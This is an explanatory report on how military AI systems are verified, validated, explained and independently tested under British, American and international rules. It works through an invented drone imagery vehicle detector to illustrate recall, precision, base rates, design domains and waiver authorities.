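# Verifying, validating and explaining AI in defence systems, and whether universities can be the independent testers

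## What it means to verify, validate and explain a military AI system

Armed forces use software to recognise objects in surveillance imagery, plan logistics, propose courses of action and steer uncrewed vehicles. Much of this software is now built with machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules. Before commanders rely on such a system, somebody has to verify it, which means showing that it meets its specification, and validate it, which means showing that it serves the people who will use it. The system also needs to be explainable, meaning that those people can understand it well enough to know when to believe it.

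Verification and validation are older than AI, and defence ministries have included them in their rules for it. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's counterpart, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), covers all kinds of AI. The ministry describes it as the principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI.

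To illustrate these terms with an invented example, suppose that an army flies a drone over a contested district, and a machine-learning detector marks military vehicles in the imagery for an analyst to check. Each day the detector processes 10,000 candidate objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and 9,900 are other things, such as cars, tractors, sheds and boulders.

### Verification and validation

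Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation shows that it meets its users' needs in the setting where they will use it. The UK Ministry of Defence expresses these as the questions "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing".

A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the contract for the vehicle detector requires it to classify at least 98 per cent of candidate objects correctly. If 9,900 of 10,000 objects are not military vehicles, a detector that never marks anything scores 99 per cent, which meets the requirement but is useless to the analyst. Verification cannot expose this fault because it only checks the system against the requirement, and the requirement itself is flawed. A detector can also fail verification but pass validation, for example if it exceeds a contractual limit on processing time by half a second and the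 analysts who use it do not notice or mind the delay.

Recall and precision would have revealed the silent detector's failure. Recall is the share of real positives that a model finds, here the number of military vehicles it marks divided by 100. Precision is the share of a model's positive outputs that are correct, here the share of its marks that are on real military vehicles. The silent detector's recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no marks to divide by. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test strategies to include such measures.

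"Validation" has other meanings in test reports. People who build simulations use it for checking that a simulation represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it this way in its glossary. Machine-learning developers use it for tuning a model while they are still building it. A supplier who reports a "validation accuracy" of 96 per cent has therefore usually measured the model on data that the developers were using to adjust it, and an analyst may never have examined the system. The UK and the US also use different names for datasets, roughly as follows.

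| What the data are for | British term | American term |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model | Training data | Training dataset |
| Tuning the model and judging when it has trained enough | Test data | Validation dataset |
| Measuring the finished model on data that developers and testers share | No separate term | Test dataset |
| Measuring the finished model by a separate team | Verification data | Independent test dataset |

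The dataset in the bottom row provides the strongest evidence because it is the hardest for developers to tune a system to. The American manual forbids testers to share it with developers at all.

### Testing, evaluating and deciding to field

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, which describes the ministry's plans to reform the field, defines test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Air Force, distinguishes testing, which is collecting data, from evaluation, which is comparing expected with actual performance so that someone else can make a decision.

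Running the vehicle detector over several thousand labelled images and counting its hits is testing. If the recall is 80 per cent, evaluation involves comparing that figure with the threshold in the test plan, finding that it falls short, and noting that the misses cluster along the edges of woods. The test data inform the fielding decision but do not settle it, because a brigade's analysts may miss even more vehicles without the detector.

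The United States divides these jobs among different offices. Contractors and government test teams run the early tests. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and an operational test agency plans and runs the later tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, approves the test plans and any exceptions for programmes on a special oversight list. A separate official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme moves on. In Britain, the front line commands, the procurement body Defence Equipment & Support and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory take part, and the company QinetiQ provides test ranges under a long-term agreement.

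Some risk always remains after testing. The risk owner is the official who accepts it and answers for the decision to field the system. The UK Ministry of Defence requires risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life, and it bases the confidence they need on how much users will rely on the system. When developers hand a system over to an operational organisation, a named senior officer in that organisation must understand and accept the risk of using it. An independent assessor, meaning a tester whose methods, management and funding do not depend on the developer or the programme, can give that officer evidence but does not take over the risk.

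### Developmental test, operational test and the conditions of use

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults and to check the system against its technical specifications. In operational testing, representative users work with the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for military use. For the vehicle detector, a developmental test might measure recall on stored images from each camera. An operational test would have a unit's own analysts use the detector on a live feed at their usual workload, while an opposing force hides its vehicles under nets and in barns. Developmental testing therefore corresponds roughly to verification, and operational testing to validation.

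A National Academies committee reports that the Air Force traditionally completed developmental testing before operational testing. A system that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. A system that passed both could be fielded. The committee concludes that this process worked well for most weapon systems for about 70 years but fails for AI, because developers must keep training and evaluating a model as operating conditions change. One team of testers therefore never has a finished product to hand to the next. The committee is certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

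Testers therefore need a written operational design domain, which sets out the conditions of terrain, weather, sensors, targets and enemy action in which a system is meant to work. The vehicle detector's might read "open farmland, daylight, no snow, one type of camera". The UK Ministry of Defence holds that nobody should expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, and that nobody can guarantee freedom from error even inside it. The ministry therefore asks for demonstrations across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and for proof that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. A team that buys a civilian product must also work out how the military domain differs from the one its makers had in mind.

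A description in words alone may define the operating context incorrectly. Farmland in June and the same farmland after harvest both fit the description above, but images of them differ, and a model can respond to features that a person would ignore. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. The ministry therefore says that requirements must also describe the operating context in terms of data, including the distributions of the training and test data.

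### How a model learns, and what that does to traceability

The vehicle detector uses supervised learning, the form of machine learning that the American manual treats as most mature for testing. Developers collect image patches, and people label each one "military vehicle" or "other". These labels are the ground truth. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an image patch x and the full list of parameters θ, the model outputs a score f(x, θ) between 0 and 1, which rises as the patch looks more like a military vehicle.

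Training begins with more or less arbitrary parameters. The learning algorithm runs a batch of patches through the function, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, until the error on held-back patches stops falling. Someone then picks a threshold score, say 0.7, above which the software draws a box for the analyst.

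Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, and those parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. For example, nobody can identify the parameter that represents a gun barrel. Training also involves chance, so the same data can yield different models in different runs. A model may also overfit, learning noise or accidental correlations as if they were the pattern. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on dirt tracks, the detector may partly rely on the tracks to identify tanks, and it will score well on any test set where tanks and dirt tracks appear together just as often.

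Conventional software assurance relies on tracing requirements to code and tests. Engineers break a system requirement into high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level ones, which state how it will do it. They then write code and tests for each low-level requirement. For example, if the high-level requirement is to warn the pilot when fuel runs low, the low-level one might be to compare the sensor reading with 200 kilograms every second. The code is a single comparison, and the tests try readings of 199, 200 and 201 kilograms. An inspector can follow the chain down to check that nothing is missing, or up from any line of code to see why it is there.

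For the vehicle detector, the chain from requirements to code breaks at the low-level requirements. "Mark military vehicles" is a reasonable high-level requirement, but nobody can turn it into low-level requirements, because that would mean stating in rules what every military vehicle looks like from above in every light. The code consists largely of multiplications and additions that could detect cats or tumours just as readily with different parameters, so an inspector learns nothing about vehicles by reading it line by line. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that traceability in both directions is often lost at the low-level stage, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the system requirements.

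The ministry's substitute is for developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The data therefore serve much of the purpose of a specification, and a wrong label is something like an error in the requirements document. Developers must still trace rule-based parts of the software, such as the code that converts a pixel position into a map reference, to their requirements in the usual way.

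Testers cannot try every possible input. A grey image patch of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible contents, which is a number with about 24,000 digits. Testers must therefore sample, and the Department of Defense lists reasons why samples generalise poorly for AI models, including the models' sensitivity to small changes in input and the complicated way their outputs depend on training data. A companion volume, the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), states that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

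How much this matters depends on the use. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that for some applications the difficulty of assurance is itself too great a risk, and a programme must not adopt AI. In other applications, individual errors may be tolerable if the overall outcome is acceptable, or sponsors may argue that the system is no riskier than the person or machine it replaces. The second argument has some force, since nobody can trace an analyst's judgement to a line of code either. But it holds only if someone has measured analysts' performance on the same imagery. Copies of one model will also tend to repeat the same mistake across a whole force, which a group of analysts probably won't. Sponsors have to set out such reasoning in an assurance case, a structured set of claims with supporting evidence and the argument that connects the two.

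### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

The code of hand-coded software can explain what the software does. Machine learning systems lack this explanation, so a separate vocabulary has developed. Transparency is whether people can find out that a system contains AI, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and what its known weaknesses are. The Department of Defense manual defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions, but many researchers use the word only for models whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get understandable reasons for a system's output, often from an extra tool that produces them afterwards.

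A system can have one of these properties without another. If a supplier publishes all of the vehicle detector's parameters, the detector is transparent, but its decisions are still unexplained. Another supplier might keep the model secret but highlight the turret in each image it marks, which looks like an explanation but may not show the real reason the image was marked. Official usage is looser than these definitions. In the British policy, interpretability is the wider term and covers transparency, explanations and measures of uncertainty. In the American ethical principles, "traceable" means that relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods, not that requirements can be traced to code.

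The UK Ministry of Defence says it may be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms how a model reached an individual decision. In its view, what matters is performance, which testing can establish. That position is sound for someone approving a system, who needs to know how often it errs. It is less useful to an analyst who must decide whether a particular box on the screen is an error. The ministry partly addresses this by requiring teams to identify each group that deals with a system and work out how well that group needs to understand it.

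The designer of the vehicle detector needs to know which features drive its scores, because that would reveal its reliance on dirt tracks. The analyst operating it has only seconds, and wants to know what in the image prompted the mark, how uncertain the score is and whether conditions have moved outside the design domain. Similarly, American testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react.

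A commander rarely looks at individual detection boxes, so a useful explanation covers the whole system, including where it works, how many vehicles it misses on an ordinary day, and how it performs in snow. Much of this fits in a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended use, performance and limits.

An investigator may have to examine a strike on a bus that the detector had marked as a troop carrier. The developers may have retrained the model since then, so the investigator needs the version that ran that day, along with the image, the score and threshold, the training data, and a record of what the analyst's screen displayed. The ministry requires teams to record where data came from and to keep it under configuration control, so that each version stays identifiable. If a programme has kept none of this, no explanation tool can reconstruct the decision.

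## Finding out which requirements apply and who can waive them

Before anyone tests the vehicle detector, someone has to work out which rules bind the programme and who can waive them. This depends mostly on the kind of document that contains the requirement. A statute binds the defence ministry itself, and an official can waive it only where the statute allows. Policy binds the ministry's staff, and the person who issued it can usually change it or grant exceptions. Guidance is not binding, but a team that ignored it may struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

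### British policy

JSP 936 is a UK Ministry of Defence policy, and it covers the vehicle detector because the ministry lists object recognition in surveillance systems as an example of AI within scope. Office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope where the resulting risk is low. In the policy, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that teams apply as far as they can. The policy binds ministry staff, but a supplier has to comply only with what the ministry's team writes into the contract. If the contract gives no access to the training data, an assessor may be unable to check it.

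The UK Ministry of Defence says teams "must" demonstrate the system across its whole design domain, demonstrate that it behaves safely outside that domain, and retest both old and new behaviours after an update. But it says only that they "should" provide evidence that their testing was sufficient, such as a measure of how much of the design domain the tests covered. A supplier could fly the detector over one field, one wood and one village, call that a demonstration across the domain, and arguably comply. The commissioning team can prevent this by including coverage in the acceptance criteria.

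The rules on explanation are also split between "must" and "should". Working out how much each group needs to understand is a "must". Giving those groups the means to understand is a "should", as is designing models with explanations and measures of uncertainty that each group can follow. However, one of the ministry's five ethical principles is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and planning documents must include steps to meet those principles. A team that offered no explanation would therefore have trouble claiming compliance, but teams have a lot of freedom over the form an explanation takes.

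The policy's independence requirements are fairly weak. Teams must keep the verification data separate, but the policy does not require the verification team to work for a different company or have its own funding. Large projects and those with significant ethical risk should also have an independent mechanism for ethics assurance.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some AI applications cannot meet all of these requirements. It lets teams tailor the policy, provided that they assess the extra risk and manage it. The cover note is more relaxed still: it describes the policy as in many ways an ideal end state, and asks teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The tailoring clause names no official who must agree. What decides the seniority of the approver is a separate table of ethical risk ratings:

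- Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or by exception to ministers.
- Major risks go to department-wide bodies such as the Investment Approvals Committee.
- Moderate and minor risks stay within the service or organisation that runs the project.

Teams must refer AI used to apply force, as well as novel and contentious applications, to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit when the risk is serious enough that the department's top leaders should own it.

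The rating is based on residual risk, the risk left over if the safeguards work as intended, so a team can game the table by counting on safeguards that haven't been tested. Suppose the detector's team considers a mistaken strike on a bus a critical risk, then lowers the rating to moderate because an analyst checks every box on the screen. Approval now stays within the army, even though nobody may have tested whether a tired analyst with 300 boxes to check notices the bus. An assessor should ask which safeguards lowered the rating and test those early, because the choice of approver depends on them.

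Teams whose programmes have safety functions also need to read Defence Standard 00-055, the ministry's primary standard for safety-related software. The only AI it currently addresses is machine learning. For aircraft, they also need to read the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from the body that regulates British military flying. The notice applies to AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It would not cover the vehicle detector while the detector only draws boxes around vehicles for an analyst, but it would if the detector began steering the drone towards them.

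The notice is guidance, so it contains no requirements to waive, but the authority's underlying regulations still apply. Applicants for certified aircraft should use a formal review item to seek the authority's agreement to their approach to AI assurance. Teams with uncertified drones should approach the authority early. The scrutiny they receive depends partly on the risk to people's lives.

The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test for correct performance in all foreseeable operating conditions, and says testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". It takes the same view of complex conventional software. Since testers can only cover a sample of conditions, the authority wants the remaining confidence to come from how the developers built the system. It recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, with conventionally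 built safety monitors to limit what the whole system can do. It also points applicants to published methods, including one from the University of York for building a safety case around a machine-learning component. A team that cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists still has to gather evidence through trials and analysis, and keep watching for counter-evidence in service.

### American law and test policy

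The United States has put some of its testing rules into statute. The Department of Defense cites several sections of Title 10 of the US Code as authority for its manual on AI. The most important for a tester is section 4171, which bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the plan in writing before that testing can begin.

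To protect independence, section 4171 also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of a major programme, unless they would also operate or support the system in combat. The section also bars the Director from hiring advisers on a major system that they helped to develop, produce or test, but he can waive this if he finds in writing that they will be impartial. This rule could apply to a university laboratory that trained part of a model and later offered to assess it. The Secretary of Defense can waive the live-fire tests required by section 4172 by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

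The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) extends similar arrangements to smaller programmes. The Director can add a programme to his oversight list if Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical warfighting capability. Operational testing of a listed programme cannot start until he approves the test plan, which must normally reach him at least 30 days beforehand. He must also agree to later changes in the plan, and he sends an independent report to the Secretary's office and to the defence committees in Congress. The operational test agency must be a US government organisation, so a university can support the test but cannot run it.

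As a result, the legal basis for the same approval differs between programmes. The law requires the Director to approve the test plan for a new bomber, and only Congress can remove that requirement. For much military AI software, such as a vehicle detector that costs a few million dollars, the requirement comes from departmental policy and applies only if the software is on the list.

The manual on AI, 5000.101, is subordinate to the instruction, and the Director can approve exceptions to the manual for programmes on the list. The December 2024 version does not cover generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense plans to add them when test procedures mature. When the department buys a language model through its acquisition system, the general instruction therefore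 applies but the manual's detailed rules for AI do not.

Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for weapons. The 2023 text requires verification and validation, realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive probably doesn't cover a detector that only helps an analyst, but it does cover the same model in a missile's seeker.

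The directive may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published the week of the deadline, treats the update as still to come. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions but keeping their structure, at a time when people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. New definitions could change whether an unchanged system needs the senior review, so a test plan should record which edition of the directive it follows.

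Even a diligent programme office can miss a rule. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and an invented conventional one through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition process. At each step they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. They found weak or missing direction on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Much of the direction that exists is in supplementary documents, outside the forms and reviews that a programme office works through, so each office interprets it for itself.

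Their table of the principal documents, compiled in November 2025, includes the department's 2020 instruction on testing. It omits the manual on AI and Instruction 5000.98, which replaced the operational part of the 2020 instruction in December 2024. Instruction 5000.98 tells programme managers to set criteria that trigger a new evaluation when performance drifts, so some of the gap that Lugo and Davis report may come from their choice of documents. But if two researchers mapping the rules left these documents out of their main list, a busy programme office could easily overlook them.

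### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also requires the department to make the newest commercial AI models available within 30 days of public release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that may not reliably do what its users intend.

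The board matters because many of the American testing rules are policy. In principle it could waive the rule that testers withhold data from developers, or the requirement that the Director approve a small programme's test plan, but it could not waive section 4171, which is statute.

The 30-day target is also hard to meet alongside operational testing. If a language model were on the oversight list, its test plan would normally have to reach the Director 30 days before the test began, so the fielding deadline would arrive before the test had started. The parties can agree on a shorter timetable. They would still have to write the plan without the manual, which does not apply to generative AI, so the department's test procedures are least developed for the models with the tightest deadline.

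NSPM-11 is likewise an attempt to speed up the use of advanced AI while protecting it from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises its assurance aims as making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its waivers, which last up to a year, let an agency keep a contract that the memorandum would otherwise require it to terminate, but they do not exempt anyone from testing. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable throughout.

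Congress has added a requirement that the board cannot remove. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to set up a team from several of its offices to assess and oversee AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a department-wide assessment framework. The act leaves most of the framework's content to the department, so the framework may not be demanding.

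The Pentagon makes its case for speed most clearly in a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must accept existing test results from other services and agencies where commanders face the same threat. They must also give interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be the Pentagon's own release carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that one department-wide process should cut approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks.

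The argument against repeating safety reviews is a good one for equipment such as I-beams and radios, which behave much the same at every base. A base without drone defences is also at risk, and a second review of an identical system may find nothing new. The memo forbids such repeats unless a material change creates a new risk. It is harder to say what counts as a material change for a learned model. A drone detector that passed its tests in Arizona could have the same hardware, software and purpose at a base in Alaska, but snow would change the data it receives. An assessor would have to argue that a change in the data is a material change, and the memo's wording could support either answer.

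The memo also makes refusing a request more work. An official who rejects one has to send a signed explanation to a joint task force, and if an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester has to notify the Secretary's office. Neither account of the memo mentions a similar duty to explain an approval. An official who has doubts but little evidence may find it easier to approve the request. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, so teams should check which text they are using.

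*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 pays lip service to constitutional rights while speeding up deployment. The complaint is mainly about surveillance and civil liberties, so it would stand even if every system worked perfectly.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the revision of the US military's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that is true today, testers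 would need different evidence for a system that acts while a person monitors it, such as whether that person can intervene in time.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more sympathetic to NSPM-11. It calls on Congress to write the memo's assurance and accountability mechanisms into law, along with the revised weapons directive. Doing so would also prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving those requirements.

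I think the main question is whether the time saved comes from reusing and overlapping tests or from omitting them. The counter-drone memo mostly describes reuse and overlap, and its interim approvals presuppose some testing. The 30-day target for new models is more worrying, because a new model has no earlier military test results to reuse. Not every recent rule loosens requirements. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. Developers must review and test it about as rigorously as human-written code, and record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

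The officials whose signatures a team needs are also changing. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership. In December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described deadlines for setting up another organisation, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A waiver should therefore name the requirement, the official, the legal basis and the expiry date, so that the official's successor can tell what remains untested.

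### International law, Europe and India

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol has no provision for waiving this duty. Britain is a party, but the United States and India are not. The Pentagon nevertheless requires legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy.

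A lawyer needs test results to apply the article, even though it does not prescribe a test, an explanation or an outside reviewer. The results matter because a unit's ability to direct an AI-guided weapon at a particular military target depends on how often the model mistakes other things for that target, and in what conditions. The American counter-drone memo gives lawyers about 10 days for such reviews. That period starts only when they have the necessary information, so a lawyer without error rates for the intended environment has grounds to say it has not started.

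In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles, which are not legally binding, include that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying such weapons. An expert group has since worked on elements of a possible further agreement, with the convention's November 2026 review conference as its target. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it, so a programme would also have to check whether its government had done so.

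The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But if a company sells the vehicle detector to both an army and a civilian agency that monitors traffic, the civilian version can fall under the act. The army might then be able to obtain documents that the company prepared for civilian regulators, though they would describe civilian conditions of use. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025, but the agency cannot compel member states to follow it.

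India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework provides guidelines, so a programme would have to turn the principles into contractual requirements before it could hold a supplier to them.

### What the rules require on testing, explanation and independence

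| Rule and status | Testing | Explanation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (policy) | Must cover the design domain and show safe behaviour outside it | Must analyse what each group needs to understand; should design models for it | Separate verification data and team, which may belong to the supplier |
| Military Aviation Authority, 2025 notice (guidance) | Trials and analysis, backed by development assurance | Through the ministry's ethical principles | Authority agrees the assurance approach for certified aircraft |
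| Title 10, section 4171 (US law) | Operational testing before full production of major weapons | No specific duty | Director approves plans; contractor staff mostly excluded |
| US Department of Defense, Instruction 5000.98 (policy) | Realistic conditions and trained operators | Detail left to the AI manual | Government test agency; Director reports separately on listed programmes |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 (policy) | Tests of the model and the whole system; generative AI excluded | Testers assess whether users can interpret and predict the system | Testers withhold data from developers |
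| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text (US policy) | Verification, validation and realistic tests of weapons | Relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology | Senior review of some autonomous weapons |
| White House, NSPM-11 (presidential direction) | AI should be reliable, robust and controllable | Not among its assurance aims | Not among its assurance aims |
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2026 (US law) | Department-wide assessment framework by June 2027 | Left to the framework | The department's own team |
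| Article 36 (treaty law) | Legal review, with no set test method | No specific duty | Each state reviews its own weapons |
| EU AI Act (EU law) | Exclusively military systems exempt | Exclusively military systems exempt | Exclusively military systems exempt |
| India's 2024 framework (guidance) | Reliability, robustness and safety | Transparency | Not among its five principles |

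## Turning a military need into claims a tester can check

An army that wants a vehicle detector may start with a requirement such as "finds enemy vehicles reliably". A tester cannot check this because it sets no limit on misses or false detections and doesn't specify where or when the detector has to work. If both sides drive the same model of tank, the imagery also can't show which tanks are the enemy's, so the claims can only be about military vehicles, and somebody else has to work out whose they are.

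*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for civilian developers that flags requirements that use vague terms such as "fast", combine several conditions or lack acceptance criteria. Developers state what the user needs, refine it into a metric and a threshold, and link a test to it. In one example, a medical service must not give a diagnosis from a poor image, so the technical requirement is to reject images whose blur metric, the "variance of Laplacian", is above 0.35. But that metric normally rises as an image gets sharper, so unless the developers have inverted the scale, the service would reject sharp images and keep blurred ones.

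A requirement can be testable and still wrong, so someone has to check it against the original need. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the University of York's method for machine-learning safety cases, describes two common ways to do this. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them exactly and see what happens.

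### Defining the conditions of use

The detector's design domain was "open farmland, daylight, no snow, one type of camera". To test across that domain, the team has to break it into dimensions that vary. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a road-sign recognition system, where 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but want the team to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

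For the vehicle detector, six vehicle types, five backgrounds, four light levels, four camera heights and four kinds of concealment make 1,920 combinations. Data from normal operations will contain few cases that combine several difficulties, such as a truck under a net at the edge of a wood at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want verification data to concentrate on difficult cases within the domain. This matters more in war than on the roads, because an enemy who learns that the detector often misses vehicles under nets at dusk will exploit that weakness.

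If a target such as "recall of at least 95 per cent" does not specify the test conditions, the supplier can choose them, and could meet the target using only pictures of parked tanks taken at noon in June.

The team also needs a claim about what the system does when conditions fall outside the domain. In one AMLAS example, a self-driving car monitors the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. For the detector, the claim might be that it stops drawing boxes within five seconds of the light falling below a stated level, and displays the reason to the analyst.

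### Analysing hazards

A hazard analysis works out how a system's errors could lead to harm. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for AI that covers the ways data can fail, and teams must report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts damage to the mission as a harm, alongside injury and damage to property. Under that definition, a detector that wastes a day of analysts' time can be hazardous even if nobody gets hurt.

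The analysis covers the consequences of each kind of error. If the detector misses a tank, the analyst may report that a road is clear and a convoy may drive into an ambush. If it marks a bus as a troop carrier and a tired analyst agrees, the result may be a strike on civilians. If it mistakes a boulder for a vehicle, the analyst usually loses a few seconds.

These differences mean that one overall error rate is not enough. Suppose that 20 of the 9,900 objects that are not military vehicles are buses, and the detector flags all 20. That adds only 0.2 percentage points to the share of the 9,900 wrongly flagged, so the detector could meet a generous overall limit while getting every bus wrong. Buses therefore need a separate claim, with their own test images.

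Hawkins and colleagues let a team set lower requirements for the model where a person or another component can catch its errors. But they say the team should account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The analyst's check therefore needs its own claim, for example that analysts reject at least 90 per cent of false marks.

Specialists from different fields should do this analysis together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both groups may be satisfied even though neither has checked whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by altering what its sensors detect.

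### Setting performance targets

Suppose the army asks for a detector that finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of other objects. On an ordinary day, the detector scans 100 military vehicles and 9,900 other objects. If it just meets the requirement, it finds 95 of the vehicles but also raises 495 false alerts, so only 16 per cent of its 590 alerts are right.

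The cause is the base rate, the share of objects that really are military vehicles. If r is recall, f is the share of other objects wrongly flagged and b is the base rate, then:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The same detector therefore gives very different results depending on what it looks at:

| Military vehicles per 10,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
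|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 500 | 2% |

A supplier who tests on equal numbers of vehicles and other objects can honestly report the figure in the top row. A buyer should therefore ask for recall and the false-flag rate separately, and calculate precision for the expected base rate.

If 90 per cent of alerts must be right, 95 true alerts allow only about 10.6 false ones. Dividing 10.6 by 9,900 gives a false-flag rate of about 0.11 per cent, roughly 47 times lower than the original target. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts misclassification rates for common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. On those figures, 0.11 per cent is close to the best a buyer could expect.

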